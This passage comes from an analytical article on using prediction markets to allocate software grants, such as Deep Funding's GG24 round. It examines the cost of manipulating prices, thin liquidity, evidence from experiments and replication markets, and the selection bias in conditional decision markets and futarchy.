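| Share of the pot from 3% to 4% | 10,000 | $104 | $14 | $3,500 |
| Share of the pot from 3% to 10% | 10,000 | $749 | $365 | $24,500 |

A trader who reverses the push from 3 to 4 percent expects to earn $14, and she has to know the project well enough to be sure that 4 percent is too high. She would expect to earn $365 from reversing the push to 10 percent, which is also much easier to notice, so a sensible attacker would keep to small pushes. Other projects also have a reason to resist, since the money comes from their shares. But $3,500 spread over 97 projects is about $36 each, and each project would rather leave the work to another.

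The penalty shrinks further if the jury may never judge the case. Buterin's scheme returns the bets on unjudged cases, so if the jury judged 2 percent of cases, the expected loss in the first example would fall from $511 to $10. The expected profit of the trader who corrects the price would fall by the same proportion, though she would still have to tie up $588. The organiser would need a market 50 times as deep to restore the original penalty.

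Deep Funding's "if judged" tokens avoid this weakness because they pay more when the jury judges fewer projects, which keeps the average stakes the same. But this makes every bet riskier, for honest traders as well as attackers.

### The GG24 market

When the operators wrote their status report, model builders had placed about $1,500 in trades on the GG24 markets, which were to divide $350,000 among projects. A project that raised its share by one percentage point would gain $3,500, more than twice the amount traded by then. The operators don't seem to have published a later total.

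The $1,500 suggests that few people were around to notice an attack. It doesn't show what an attack would have cost, because that depends on the market's liquidity, and the status report gives no liquidity figure for GG24.

The operators illustrate their argument with a project that buys its own UP token until its originality score reaches 100 percent. If the jury later sets the score at 80 percent, each UP token pays 80 cents, and traders who bought DOWN tokens for less than 20 cents make a profit.

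The example leaves out the grant. If the project's weight is worth $35,000, it keeps all of that instead of $28,000, a gain of $7,000 before trading losses. It loses about 20 cents on each token it buys at close to a dollar, so it would have to buy 35,000 tokens to lose the whole gain. But anyone can supply those tokens by splitting a dollar into an UP and a DOWN token, selling the UP for 99 cents, and keeping the DOWN, which has cost one cent and will pay 20. A few alert traders could therefore ruin an attack this crude. Traders would have less to gain, and less reason to be sure, if the project moved its score from 80 to 85 percent.

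As another defence, the operators can override prices when they suspect manipulation or, according to Gitcoin's page, when volatility is high. That could cancel a last-minute jump, but honest traders also make a price volatile when they correct it, and a small push may not raise suspicion or cause high volatility.

*Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) reports an experiment in which managers could base decisions on market prices. When manipulators were in the market, the managers underused the information in the prices. They also chose worse policies when they suspected manipulation but there was none.

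### Attacks in the laboratory

Manipulators have succeeded in some experiments with paid volunteers and failed in others, seemingly depending on what they stood to gain. Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) had people trade an asset that would pay one of three amounts. They told half the traders one of the two wrong amounts and told the rest the other, so between them the traders had enough information to identify the right one. Some traders also earned a bonus that rose with the median price. The others knew that these traders wanted a higher price and allowed for it, and the manipulators had no real effect on accuracy.

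In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues (2008) added onlookers who had to forecast the asset's value from its price. Some traders earned a bonus for each onlooker they steered towards a particular answer. These traders tried to influence the onlookers, but the onlookers' forecasts were no less accurate.

In both experiments the manipulators still bore their trading losses. Deck, Lin and Porter removed that restraint in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (2011). Eight traders bet on which of two equally likely events had happened, each with a private clue that was right two times in three. In 16 of the 20 periods, a manipulator who knew the answer joined them, holding a third of the money in the market. Her pay depended only on how much money forecasters watching the market put on the wrong event.

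In two sessions without manipulators, the correlation between the average price and the best estimate from all the clues was 0.69 and 0.59. In the session with manipulators it was 0.02, so the price was useless. Forecasters with no experience of such markets did worse than chance, with a correlation of −0.51 between their investments and the truth. The manipulators made a trading profit in almost 70 percent of the periods they played, although they had no reason to seek one.

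An applicant whose possible grant is much larger than her stake is more like these manipulators than the earlier ones. But Deck and colleagues deliberately designed the experiment to favour the manipulators, and they ran only one session of each kind. Their manipulators could also mislead in either direction, whereas everyone knows which way an applicant wants to push the market. The experiment is good evidence that a market can fail completely, but it provides little evidence of how often one would.

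It also suggests a way to detect manipulation. The manipulators took part in 57 percent of trades but placed only 22 percent of the offers to buy or sell. The most successful forecasters ignored the price and watched the offers. Deep Funding's organisers can't easily do the same, because traders there deal with an automated market maker instead of posting offers to each other.

The amount of money on each side also matters. In a computer simulation, *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) found that a biased trader needed about 40 percent of all the capital in the market to distort the price meaningfully, though the threshold depends on the simulation's settings. If the $1,500 in GG24 were all the capital on the other side, a newcomer would reach 40 percent with $1,000.

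### How long a false price lasts

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) tested this in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, using 817 markets on Manifold, a site where people traded with a play currency they could turn into charitable donations. They randomly chose whether to push each market's probability up five percentage points, push it down five, or leave it alone. Each push cost at most about two dollars.

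Just after the trades, prices in the two pushed groups were ten points further apart than they would otherwise have been. This extra gap shrank to 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60. Other traders had undone less than half of the manipulation in two months, even though Rasooly and Rozzi made only one trade in each market and did nothing to defend the new price.

They attribute this partly to traders learning from the price. A trader who sees the price rise may conclude that somebody has information she lacks and raise her own estimate. In their model, the more traders learn from the price, the less of a price change they reverse, and if they have no opinions of their own, they reverse none of it. A five-point change is also small enough to look plausible.

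Traders reversed more of the push in some markets. When Metaculus carried the same question, they reversed 47 percent within a week, compared with 23 percent when it did not, though this difference could be chance. In the quarter of markets with the most traders, they reversed 37 percent. Rasooly and Rozzi later repeated the test on 110 Manifold markets with a currency that users could exchange for dollars. Prices there seemed to recover faster, but the effect of the pushes, which cost $15.72 on average, was again visible for the whole week or so that they recorded prices.

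This experiment is the most worrying one for a grant fund because the attacker needed so little. Deep Funding's traders also have few outside estimates of a software library's value. The organisers released the jury's weights for 50 of the GG24 repositories, which gave traders a reference like the one Metaculus provides, but traders still had none for the other 48.

### Attacks on real markets

Earlier research was more reassuring. Deck and colleagues cite a study by Rhode and Strumpf of a century of attempts to manipulate political betting markets. It found that nearly every attempt moved prices at first, but that traders quickly moved them back. The best-known recent suspect is a trader on the Intrade exchange who lost millions of dollars backing Mitt Romney in the 2012 US presidential election. Nobody has proved the trader's motive, but if it was to make Romney look stronger, the trader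 was paying for publicity and the prospect of a loss would not have been a deterrent.

The same uncertainty surrounds newer cases on Polymarket, a large prediction market that records its trades on a public blockchain. Inkl's *Polymarket faces fresh insider trading scrutiny* (August 2026) relayed a report that large bets on Benjamin Netanyahu in Israel's election might be meant to move the odds rather than to make money.

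Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, estimated how much money it takes to move a price by measuring how far prices shifted per dollar traded in each market in 2024 and 2025. Where they could detect an effect, about $22,000 of one-sided trading typically accompanied a five-point move. The typical amount was about $5,000 in the least prominent fifth of the markets they compared and $57,000 in the most prominent fifth.

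Someone who wants a false price in the news gains little from markets that are cheap to move, because journalists rarely quote them. Ibrahim and Zaki found that the press cited fewer than 1 percent of large price moves in the least prominent markets within a week, compared with 7 percent in the most prominent. Grant markets lack this protection because the fund acts on every price, even in obscure markets. But a grant applicant may lose more money than a Polymarket trader, who can sell her position once the headline is out and recover part of what she spent. The applicant has to keep the price up until the fund reads it, and may then have nobody to sell to.

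High trading volume doesn't prove that a market is safe, because people can fake it by trading with themselves. Columbia University researchers estimated that such wash trading made up around 60 percent of Polymarket's volume in December 2024 and about 20 percent in early October 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Deep Funding's operators list the amount wagered as one measure of success, and a few busy accounts could inflate that too.

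#### Changing the outcome instead of the price

A trader can also manipulate the outcome a market forecasts instead of the market itself. The clearest case is Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract, which paid a dollar if Bitcoin was worth more at the end of five minutes than at the start. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, found that after the contract launched on 12 February 2026, a burst of Bitcoin trading appeared on the Binance exchange in the last ten seconds of each period. Net buying or selling in those seconds rose by about half, and part of the price change reversed within ten seconds, as it would if traders were pushing the price rather than reacting to news.

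The pushes changed some of the outcomes. A side that the market rated at 90 percent or more just before the close lost 1 percent of the time in ordinary periods, but 34 percent of the time when a large push ran against it. Dai and colleagues identified 821 accounts that made $8.2 million in about two months from the periods with large pushes, mostly at the expense of small traders.

In August 2026 Polymarket began to settle the contract on an average price, which from 14 August covered the final 60 seconds, so a ten-second push moved the settlement price only a sixth as much. A group of 921 accounts made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the change and $8,000 in the 79 days after it. Dai and colleagues chose the accounts by their profits, so some had probably been lucky, and the group's profits would have fallen even under the old rule. But the unusual trading on Binance largely disappeared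 as well, so the new rule almost certainly worked.

"Mention markets" are even easier to influence, because people bet on whether somebody will say a particular word and the speaker can decide the result by saying it. According to Inkl, the US regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), had reportedly opened an investigation into them, and the exchange Kalshi suspended its sports versions. *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) points out that federal commodities law covers contracts on CFTC-regulated exchanges, so a manipulator there risks punishment as well as her stake. Traders who use pseudonyms on a blockchain are harder to punish.

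In Deep Funding, the jury's judgments determine the result, as the Bitcoin price does on Polymarket. Anyone with an ENS name can join the jury, so a trader could buy a project's tokens and then praise the project as a juror. The main obstacle would be the committee that filters the judgments. Collecting more judgments on each project would also make each one count for less, as averaging does on Polymarket.

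Insider trading is a separate problem. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* found that bets on unlikely military events succeeded 52 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for unlikely political events in general, which suggests that some bettors knew what was coming. A Deep Funding juror who traded on unpublished judgments would cheat other traders, but her trades would push the price towards the jury's view, so the grants would be no less accurate by the jury's standard.

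### When the market can defend itself

The operators are right if traders reverse nearly every push before the fund reads the price. The share they must reverse depends on the ratio of the attacker's loss to her gain. In the example where a project loses $511 to gain $14,000, the attack is profitable on average if the false price has more than a 3.7 percent chance of surviving, so traders would have to reverse over 96 percent of such pushes. For the project that raises its share from 3 to 4 percent, they would have to reverse 99.6 percent. Traders in a busy election market might manage that just before it closes. Manifold's traders fell far short of that in two months, and there is little reason to expect better from a market with $1,500 of trades.

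A fund can guard against last-minute attacks by paying out on an average price. If GG24 used the average over its final two weeks, a push in the last hour would count for only 1/336 of its size. To move the average much, a project would have to keep its price up in full view of other traders. This helps only if other traders are paying attention. In Rasooly and Rozzi's study, false prices lasted for weeks with no further effort, so an attacker in a quiet market could push the price up early and wait.

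A cap on how far trading can move each project from its opening weight would limit the gains from manipulation even if nobody was watching for it. With a limit of one-fifth, a project that opened at 3.3 percent, the share the market gave Foundry at the status report, could gain at most $2,310 from an attack. But the cap would also limit honest traders. If the model that set the opening weights gave a project half the weight it deserved, they could raise that weight by only a fifth.

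## Do thinly traded markets know enough?

Even without attackers, a price reflects only what traders knew and thought worth betting on. At the time of the status report, trades in GG24 totaled $1,500, or about $15 for each of the 98 core projects.

### Why so few people trade

Large markets attract people who trade without expecting to outsmart anyone. A farmer sells wheat in advance in case the price falls, and a football fan bets for fun. Both can accept a small loss on average, and other traders can earn that money by studying the weather or the team. A grant market has few people like this. A project that fears a small grant could in theory insure itself by selling its own token, but that would lower the token's price, which determines the size of the grant. The remaining traders are people who think a price is wrong, and they can profit only from each other or from the sponsor.

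Traders also have to leave their money in the market until the operators settle the bets. Gitcoin paid out the quadratic-funding part of GG24 by 13 November 2025, about two weeks after donations closed, but Deep Funding's traders have to wait until the end of the next round, GG25. If savings earn 4 percent a year, a trader does better by saving than by paying 97 cents for a token that is certain to pay a dollar in a year, so small pricing errors can persist even when everyone sees them.

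The biggest obstacle is probably that traders earn too little for the time research takes. Suppose the market uses the logarithmic rule with its depth parameter, *b*, set to 10,000. A trader who discovers that a project priced at 3 percent should be priced at 4 can expect to earn about $16 by correcting the price. Jurors need up to 20 minutes to compare two projects, and she would probably need longer to be sure of a one-point error. Her correction would redirect $3,500 in grants, but her expected profit is less than half a percent of that.

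### What a sponsor pays for information

A sponsor can make research more worthwhile by subsidising the market maker, and the logarithmic rule limits what this can cost. Suppose one project's token pays a full dollar and the others pay nothing. A trader who moves the winning token's price from *p* to *r* makes *b* × ln(*r*/*p*). If one trader moves it from 1 cent to 10 and another from 10 to 50, together they make as much as one trader who moves it from 1 to 50. With 98 projects at equal starting prices, the winning token starts at 1/98 of a dollar and can't rise above a dollar. The traders' combined profit, which is the sponsor's loss, is therefore at most

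*b* × ln 98,

or $4,585 if *b* is 1,000.

A grant market should cost much less than this maximum, because the jury will divide the credit among many projects. The sponsor's loss is then *b* times the average of ln(*r*/*p*) across projects, weighted by the jury's shares. As a rough guide, the operators use Zipf's law, under which the top project deserves twice as much credit as the second, three times as much as the third, and so on. Under that pattern, with *b* at 1,000, the sponsor would lose about $920 if traders moved every price from an equal share to the correct one.

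The sponsor has to choose *b* before knowing how many people will trade, and the choice affects the grants. The table shows what happens when somebody spends $25 on a project priced at 3 percent.

| *b* | Sponsor's maximum loss | Price after the trade | Change in the project's grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $458 | 24.5% | $75,100 |
| 1,000 | $4,585 | 5.4% | $8,400 |
| 10,000 | $45,850 | 3.2% | $850 |

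With *b* at 100, one person could redirect a fifth of the pot on a whim, but at 10,000, prices stay close to where they started unless traders bet a lot of money.

Deep Funding's market maker uses a different formula, but its operators describe the same trade-off in *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*. They think the final weights shouldn't depend on how much liquidity someone happened to supply, and suggest trying a version of the logarithmic rule in which *b* grows as people trade. Early traders could then move prices more easily than later ones. But the sponsor would still have to decide how fast *b* grows, and in a market with $1,500 of trades, *b* might hardly grow.

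### Did the trial market earn its $6,000?

The trial market is the only Deep Funding market with published financial results. Its operators see the $6,000 of lost liquidity as payment for information, which assumes that trading brought prices closer to the jury's scores.

The loss is some evidence for that assumption. Fees aside, an automated market maker generally loses money when traders move prices towards the final payout and gains when traders move prices away from it. But traders can also profit without knowing anything about software, for example by buying or selling one share of every outcome when the prices don't add up to a dollar.

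The organisers may also have paid traders for information that the organisers already had. The jury's judgments settled the bets, and while the market was open, entrants in the parallel contest could download many of them. A trader could have fitted weights to the public judgments and bought whatever the market had underpriced. Prices would then have moved towards the jury's scores and the market maker would have lost money, but the organisers could have made the same correction for free by fitting the weights themselves. The operators could check this by comparing the opening prices, the closing prices and a simple fit to the public judgments against the 221 judgments they held out, but they don't seem to have published such a comparison.

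The traders' results don't settle the question either. Five of the eight subsidised builders whose results the operators describe made a profit, but eight coin tosses give at least five heads 36 percent of the time. The market maker also lost money, so traders as a group had to gain, and one would expect more winners than losers even if few traders were skilled.

### How much did trading add in GG24?

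In GG24, the winner of the trial contest set the opening prices for core projects, and a language model set those for dependencies. Allan Niemerg explains in *Lessons from Building Verdict* that good opening prices for dependencies reduce the losses of the sponsor who supplies the liquidity, and give reasonable results even if few people trade. Both aims are sensible, but smaller losses for the sponsor also mean smaller profits for traders.

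Suppose the opening prices are a fifth too high for projects that make up half the total value, and a fifth too low for the rest. Those prices would misdirect a tenth of the pot, or $35,000. With *b* at 10,000, a trader who knew all the right weights could correct every price by spending $1,823, and would expect to make $204. That is an 11 percent return, but only about $2 for each project she had to study.

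The example also shows that $1,500 of trades can be enough. One builder with excellent weights could fix most of a large error with that much money, while a hundred people guessing could bet far more and fix nothing. A fund therefore learns more about a market's accuracy by comparing its prices with new judgments than by counting dollars or accounts.

In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, an entrant called Ash gives the only public comparison of the market and a model for GG24. Ash submitted the market's prices to the contest's public leaderboard and got an error of 0.3879. Ash's best model before the jury's weights came out had an error of 0.2504. By the leaderboard's standard, using the market's prices would have misdirected about $68,000 of the pot, and using the model about $44,000.

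This comparison is unfair to the market, because Ash had tuned the model over many submissions to the same leaderboard, and nobody had tuned the market's prices that way. The leaderboard also scored only some of the projects, and it is unclear how it treated the others. If it set their correct weight to zero, a market that agreed perfectly with the jury on the scored projects but gave a fifth of the money to the others would have had an error of 0.40, slightly worse than the real market's. The team Omniacs lowered its error by leaving projects blank, which suggests that the leaderboard did this. But in June wizofoz09 reported a nearly perfect score for a table that also gave money to unscored projects, which suggests that by then the leaderboard compared only the relative weights of the scored ones.

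Ash's test also doesn't separate the traders' contribution from the opening model's, since nobody has reported how the opening prices scored. Another entrant, Achankun, used the trial run's data to make a starting table, which had an error of 0.4297. If that table resembled the opening prices, which is uncertain, trading improved the allocation of about 2 percent of the money, or $7,300. Ash also doesn't say when the market prices were recorded.

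Hafeez Ullah Qureshi, an entrant, reported that removing the market's prices from a model increased its error by 51 percent. This is weaker evidence for the market than it looks, because the test used a published reference table in place of market prices, and the model was trying to reproduce that same table.

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public notice that the operators have settled the GG24 bets or paid the projects, so outsiders can't yet tell how close the final prices are to the jury's judgments. If trading stayed as light as it was at the time of the status report, the starting weights from the winning model and Niemerg's language model will mostly determine how the money is divided. The market would then serve mainly as a way for traders to challenge those weights.

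### Grant markets at Filecoin

Filecoin, a data-storage network, ran a similar experiment alongside a round of grants for past work. Traders bet, apparently with play money, on which projects would be in the top and bottom 10 percent by funding. According to *Resolving the Filecoin RetroPGF Round 2 Prediction Markets*, the market produced clear forecasts for four projects in the top category, and two of those forecasts were correct.

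Four cases are too few to measure accuracy, but many prices didn't move even after Filecoin had announced the allocations. Anyone who read the announcement could have made a risk-free profit, though only in play money, so the problem was inattention rather than lack of knowledge. Traders who overlook public results are unlikely to find subtler errors.

The market for top projects drew about three times as many participants as the one for bottom projects. The organisers suggest that well-known projects are easier to pick out, while many obscure ones have similar chances of coming last. Deep Funding is likely to have the same problem, because few people have heard of most of its thousands of dependencies.

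Clément Lesaege, who later helped design Deep Funding's market, was the most successful trader in both Filecoin markets, with a profit of 2,510 in one and 1,732 in the other. The organisers split a prize of 200 FIL, Filecoin's currency, equally among five traders, so he received the same reward as the winner with the smallest profit, 75. This gave traders little reason to do more than qualify.

### Markets on scientific findings

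The best evidence that a market can forecast many cases when a fund checks only a few comes from science. SCORE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, asked people which published findings in the social and behavioural sciences would replicate, meaning that a new study would find the same pattern. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* reports forecasts for 3,000 papers, checked against 37 replications. Only about one paper in 80 was checked, much as only a few of the cases that Deep Funding's traders forecast are checked.

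One team, Replication Markets, used surveys and prediction markets with rewards for accuracy, and it classified 73 percent of the 37 findings correctly. A second team, repliCATS, had groups discuss each paper and then combined their estimates mathematically. It got 68 percent right, a difference of only about two findings. The teams did equally well at telling apart a finding that replicated and one that didn't. Given such a pair, each team gave the first a higher chance of replicating about 76 percent of the time.

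These results are clearly better than guessing, since about half of SCORE's replications succeeded, but they give a fund little reason to prefer a market to a well-run discussion. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation with outcomes of 0.43 for market prices and 0.26 for average survey answers. With only 28 studies, that gap could also be due to chance. Both methods overestimated the share of studies that would replicate. The market forecast was 70 percent and the survey forecast was 65 percent, but 57 percent replicated.

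Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues report a more favourable result in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*. They had 162 social scientists trade on whether 41 studies would replicate, and the traders knew that only some of the studies would be repeated. Of the 12 studies with the highest prices, 10 replicated, compared with four of the 12 with the lowest. A market with fewer than 200 traders can therefore be quite informative if the organisers recruit experts.

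Experts can use a paper's reported sample size and strength of evidence to help them guess whether its finding will hold up. Deep Funding's traders have less information to guide them, even if they know the software well, because the jurors often disagree with each other.

### What AI traders change

AI makes research much cheaper. Niemerg's language model checked software dependencies for about a tenth of a cent each. At that price, even a profit of two dollars per project could be worth pursuing.

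But builders still have to lock up money, and they compete for the same small profits. The first bot to correct a price takes most of the gain. If ten builders run bots with the same information, each can expect to earn about $20 for a whole round, a tenth of the $204 in the earlier example. GG24 was open to AI traders from the start but had attracted little trading by the time of the status report.

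A sponsor could instead supply the bots itself. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) tested markets in which people traded alongside simple bots trained on 402 earlier replications. Each bot represented one of those studies. It could buy only "will replicate" contracts if that study had replicated, and only "will not replicate" contracts if it hadn't. It bought when a new paper had similar features to its study and the price was low enough.

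The test covered 30 papers, five in each of six fields, and each market ran for 12 hours. Every program had $500, enough to keep trading throughout. The people, who came from the paper's field, got $25 per market and had to make at least three trades to be paid. The mixed markets matched or beat markets of programs alone in every field except marketing and education. With five papers per field, the result for any single field doesn't mean much, but the overall result suggests that a few experts can improve a market that programs keep active.

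The sponsor still influences the price when bots trade. Chakravorti and colleagues tuned the liquidity so that neither people nor bots would dominate. A reviewer on PREreview points out that under some settings no bots trade, and under others they all do. The reviewer also notes that the paper doesn't report how many of the 30 findings replicated. Without that number, readers can't tell whether the markets did better than giving every finding the same probability.

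SCORE's automated methods did worse. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) describes three, including a market populated by bots, and reports that none was consistently good at predicting which findings would replicate. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* explains that the developers had designed these systems to predict what human experts would say. The systems imitated the general pattern of the experts' judgments moderately well but couldn't tell findings that replicated from those that didn't. Like Deep Funding, they distilled human judgment, but their predictions could be checked against replication results, and Deep Funding has no such outside check. The results show that a model can reproduce the general pattern of its jury's judgments without being right about individual cases.

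Newer systems are doing better. Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results*, from a later series of contests, found that automated forecasts separated claims that replicated from those that didn't more clearly than in the first round, though most of the scores still overlapped. The third round had only 41 claims, and Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* suggests that entrants may have relied on the replication rate from earlier rounds, which was about ten percentage points too high for the new claims. A bot that learns from one round of grants could make the same mistake in the next.

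AI traders also make it harder to interpret a price that doesn't move. If an AI sets the opening price and similar AIs do the trading, the traders may leave the price alone because they share the first AI's errors. The price would also stay the same if they had examined the project carefully and agreed, or if nobody had looked at it. A fund could test this by opening a few randomly chosen projects at deliberately wrong prices and seeing whether traders correct them. With *b* at 10,000, opening a project at 4 percent when it deserves 3 would cost the sponsor about $14 if traders corrected it. If they didn't, the fund would restore the original price before paying out and trust the other prices less.

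## Does a good forecast make a good decision?

Even an accurate market price can be a poor guide to what a fund should do. The price is a forecast of what a jury will say or what will happen to a project. To make a decision, a fund has to compare what would happen under each option, but it only ever sees the outcome of the one it chooses. It also needs a goal, which a forecast can't supply.

Deep Funding mostly avoids the problem of comparison because its traders forecast jurors' opinions, and jurors can say what share of the credit a project deserves whether or not it gets money. The problem becomes serious when a fund asks about results, such as whether projects will be better maintained if one model hands out the grants instead of another. Futarchy depends on forecasts of this kind.

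### What a conditional price measures

Suppose a fund is deciding whether to replace its committee with an AI model. It opens two markets on the share of funded projects that will still be active in two years. One counts only if the fund adopts the model, and the other if it keeps the committee. The operator refunds all bets in the market that doesn't count. Good and bad years for software are equally likely. The fund's staff know which is coming, but the traders don't.

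| | Good year | Bad year | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Model | 75% | 35% | 55% |

The model is five points worse than the committee in both kinds of year. But the staff are more willing to experiment when things are going well, so they adopt it in 80 percent of good years and 20 percent of bad ones. A trader who knows this will take adoption as a sign that a good year is probably coming. She will price the model at 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 35 = 67 percent and the committee at 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 40 = 48 percent. Both forecasts are correct, yet they make the model look 19 points better.

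The blogger Dynomight argued in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* in June 2025 that conditional prices measure correlation, while making a decision requires knowing causation. Promising to follow the prices doesn't solve this. In one of Dynomight's examples, coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time, and coin B has a 59 percent chance of always landing heads and a 41 percent chance of always landing tails. When trading ends, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price, pays a dollar per contract if it lands heads, and refunds bets on the other coin.

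Coin A is the slightly better choice, but a trader should pay more for B if she expects other people to find out before trading ends whether B always lands heads or always lands tails. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse and she will get her money back. If it always lands heads, she will get a dollar. Bolton Bailey, a Manifold user, set up this market and arranged for the answer to come out 24 hours before the close. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, a post from the site's newsletter, reports that traders pushed B to about 90 percent.

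Dynomight also proves that no payout formula can fix this if the organiser cancels bets whenever the price ends up too low. Two traders may agree about what will happen when the bet counts but disagree about what will happen when it doesn't. They expect the same payments, so they bid the same, even though they disagree about how good the option is overall.

One reader replied that a trader can safely overbid only while an option looks unlikely to win. Once her bid might cause the organiser to flip the coin, she risks having overpaid for a bad coin. This suggests that the best option could still have the highest price even if the other prices were wrong, though nobody in the discussion proved it.

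### Hanson's reply

Hanson agrees that the coin prices are biased, but argues in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that the bias arises only when somebody decides using information that appeared after traders set the prices. In the fund example, that information is what the staff know about the coming year. If the staff published it or traded on it, the prices in a good year would be 75 percent for the model and 80 percent for the committee, and the fund would rightly keep the committee.

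Hanson would also announce the time of the decision just beforehand, so that traders needn't worry about what the fund might learn later. A fund that isn't sure when to act could offer "wait" as a third option each time. In Bailey's market, the truth about coin B was known by the time trading closed, so the final prices did identify the better coin.

This is a good answer for a fund that can tell traders everything it knows. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that the bias can survive even then, because the traders each hold different information. Its example is a proposal to build a giant bronze bull in Times Square for half a billion dollars. If traders believe the market would approve the bull only in a strong economy, approval becomes a sign of a strong economy. Contracts that count only if the bull is approved then become more valuable, which makes approval more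 likely.

The essay admits that traders could just as well treat the bull as a sign of desperation, so it shows that prices can go wrong but not how often they would. Its field evidence comes from Ford, where employees bet on which car features customers would like if the company tested them. Traders were too optimistic about features with low and middling prices, perhaps because they assumed Ford would test only promising ones. But Ford may have cancelled some bets that researchers counted as losses.

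Another fix is to make some decisions at random. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5 percent of the changes that a market would otherwise approve, since skipping a good change usually does less harm than making a bad one. He says this improves only the forecast of what happens without the change.

Random decisions must be common to help much if all the bets still count. If the fund in the example flipped a coin in 5 percent of cases, the model's apparent lead would shrink only from 19 points to 17.8, because traders would still know that most adoptions happen in good years. The fund would have to flip a coin in about 79 percent of cases before the committee's price matched the model's.

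Settling bets only when a coin flip made the decision works much better. Traders then can't infer anything about the year from adoption, so the prices are the correct 55 and 60 percent. But the operator has to cancel all the other bets, which makes manipulation cheap, as in Buterin's scheme. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* gives the hypothetical example of a contractor bidding for work from officials who follow the higher price 80 percent of the time. If a coin flip decides 1 percent of cases, the contractor could commit almost 160 times the contract's value to propping up its price and still expect a profit.

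### What honest trading costs

Traders may also lie to influence the decision. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes a manager choosing between two software developers. The markets put developer A's chance of finishing on time at 60 percent and developer B's at 80 percent. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70 percent.

If she says so, the manager hires B and cancels the bets on A, so she earns nothing. If she also pushes B's price below 70 percent, the manager hires A and pays her for improving A's forecast. Her false bets on B cost her nothing because the manager refunds them. Under the logarithmic rule with *b* at 1,000, she would expect to make about $22 by getting the worse developer hired.

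The computer scientists Othman and Sandholm had already proved that if the manager always takes the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule can make honest reporting every trader's best strategy. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still cites their work as a reason that deciding by market is hard, since even a well-informed trader with no preference between the options can profit by causing a bad choice. The problem is easier with only one expert, and Othman and Sandholm also found a way to pay her so that she reveals the best option.

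Chen and colleagues worked out what a market with several traders needs. Every option must keep some chance of being chosen, whatever the prices are, and the manager must divide the usual score by that chance:

payment = ordinary score for the chosen option ÷ probability of choosing it.

If the manager hires A 5 percent of the time, the score for A's forecast counts 20 times as much. The expert then earns $22 on average by giving her honest opinion about A, so she no longer needs to get A hired. Pushing B's price down to 69 percent would now cost her about $31 on average, since the bets on B also keep their full expected value.

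These results apply to a trader who considers one trade at a time and has no stake in the decision. Someone who trades more than once may still mislead the others early and profit from their mistakes later, and a grant applicant has a stake in who wins.

The first drawback is that a public body must sometimes use a model it believes is worse. If 30 models compete and each of the 29 losers keeps a 1 percent chance of being chosen, the favourite is chosen only 71 percent of the time.

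The fund also needs large reserves. With *b* at 1,000, a yes-or-no market that opens at 50 percent can cost its sponsor at most $693. If the fund picks an option that had a 5 percent chance of being picked, the maximum rises to about $13,900, and at 1 percent it rises to $69,300. Such payments would be rare and wouldn't raise the average cost, but the fund must have the money available. Traders also need more capital, because their losses grow by the same factor.

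*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) finds that traders don't need to know each option's exact odds of being chosen, provided they trust that every option has a chance. That trust may be hard to earn, because a public body that draws the model with the worst forecast will face pressure to draw again. If traders expect it to give in, they have a reason to misreport their forecasts.

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes avoiding the lottery by having experts forecast a proxy for the result, which lets the decision maker always take the best option. A jury's opinion can serve as the proxy if jurors give it regardless of which option the fund takes. Deep Funding can therefore avoid the lottery, but it measures only what jurors think of a project, not what a grant achieved.

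### Models that never get the job

A fund choosing among AI models has an advantage over a manager hiring developers. Every model can answer every case without being in charge, so jurors can compare all the answers. But they can't see what the losing models' grants would have achieved. If one model runs the fund for five years and two-thirds of the projects succeed, nobody learns whether the runner-up would have done better.

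The fund could find out by randomly assigning each applicant to one of several models. Every model would then have some chance of deciding each case, as the theorem requires, and a bad one would control only part of the money. But measuring the difference would take a long time. If 65 percent of projects survived under one model and 60 percent under another, the fund would need about 1,500 projects per model for an 80 percent chance of detecting that gap. GG24 had 98 projects in total.

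### Sixteen films and one judge

Kleros's film experiment, Foresight, shows how badly a market's favourites can turn out. According to Kleros's *What the First Foresight Experiment Taught Us About Predicting Clément's Movie Taste* (2026), 113 people traded with real money between 5 March and 3 April 2026, some using credits of $25 or $50 from Kleros. They forecast the percentile score that Clément Lesaege would give each of 16 films if he watched it. He then watched the three films with the highest prices, plus one picked at random and one he picked himself.

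| Film | Why he watched it | Market price | ChatGPT with his history | His rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *12 Angry Men* | Top three | 71 | 30 | 27 |
| *Alien* | Top three | 70 | 55 | 23 |
| *Bacurau* | Top three | 67 | 55 | 30 |
| *Judge Dredd* | Random | 54 | 57 | 37 |
| *Demolition Man* | His choice | 61 | 61 | 76 |

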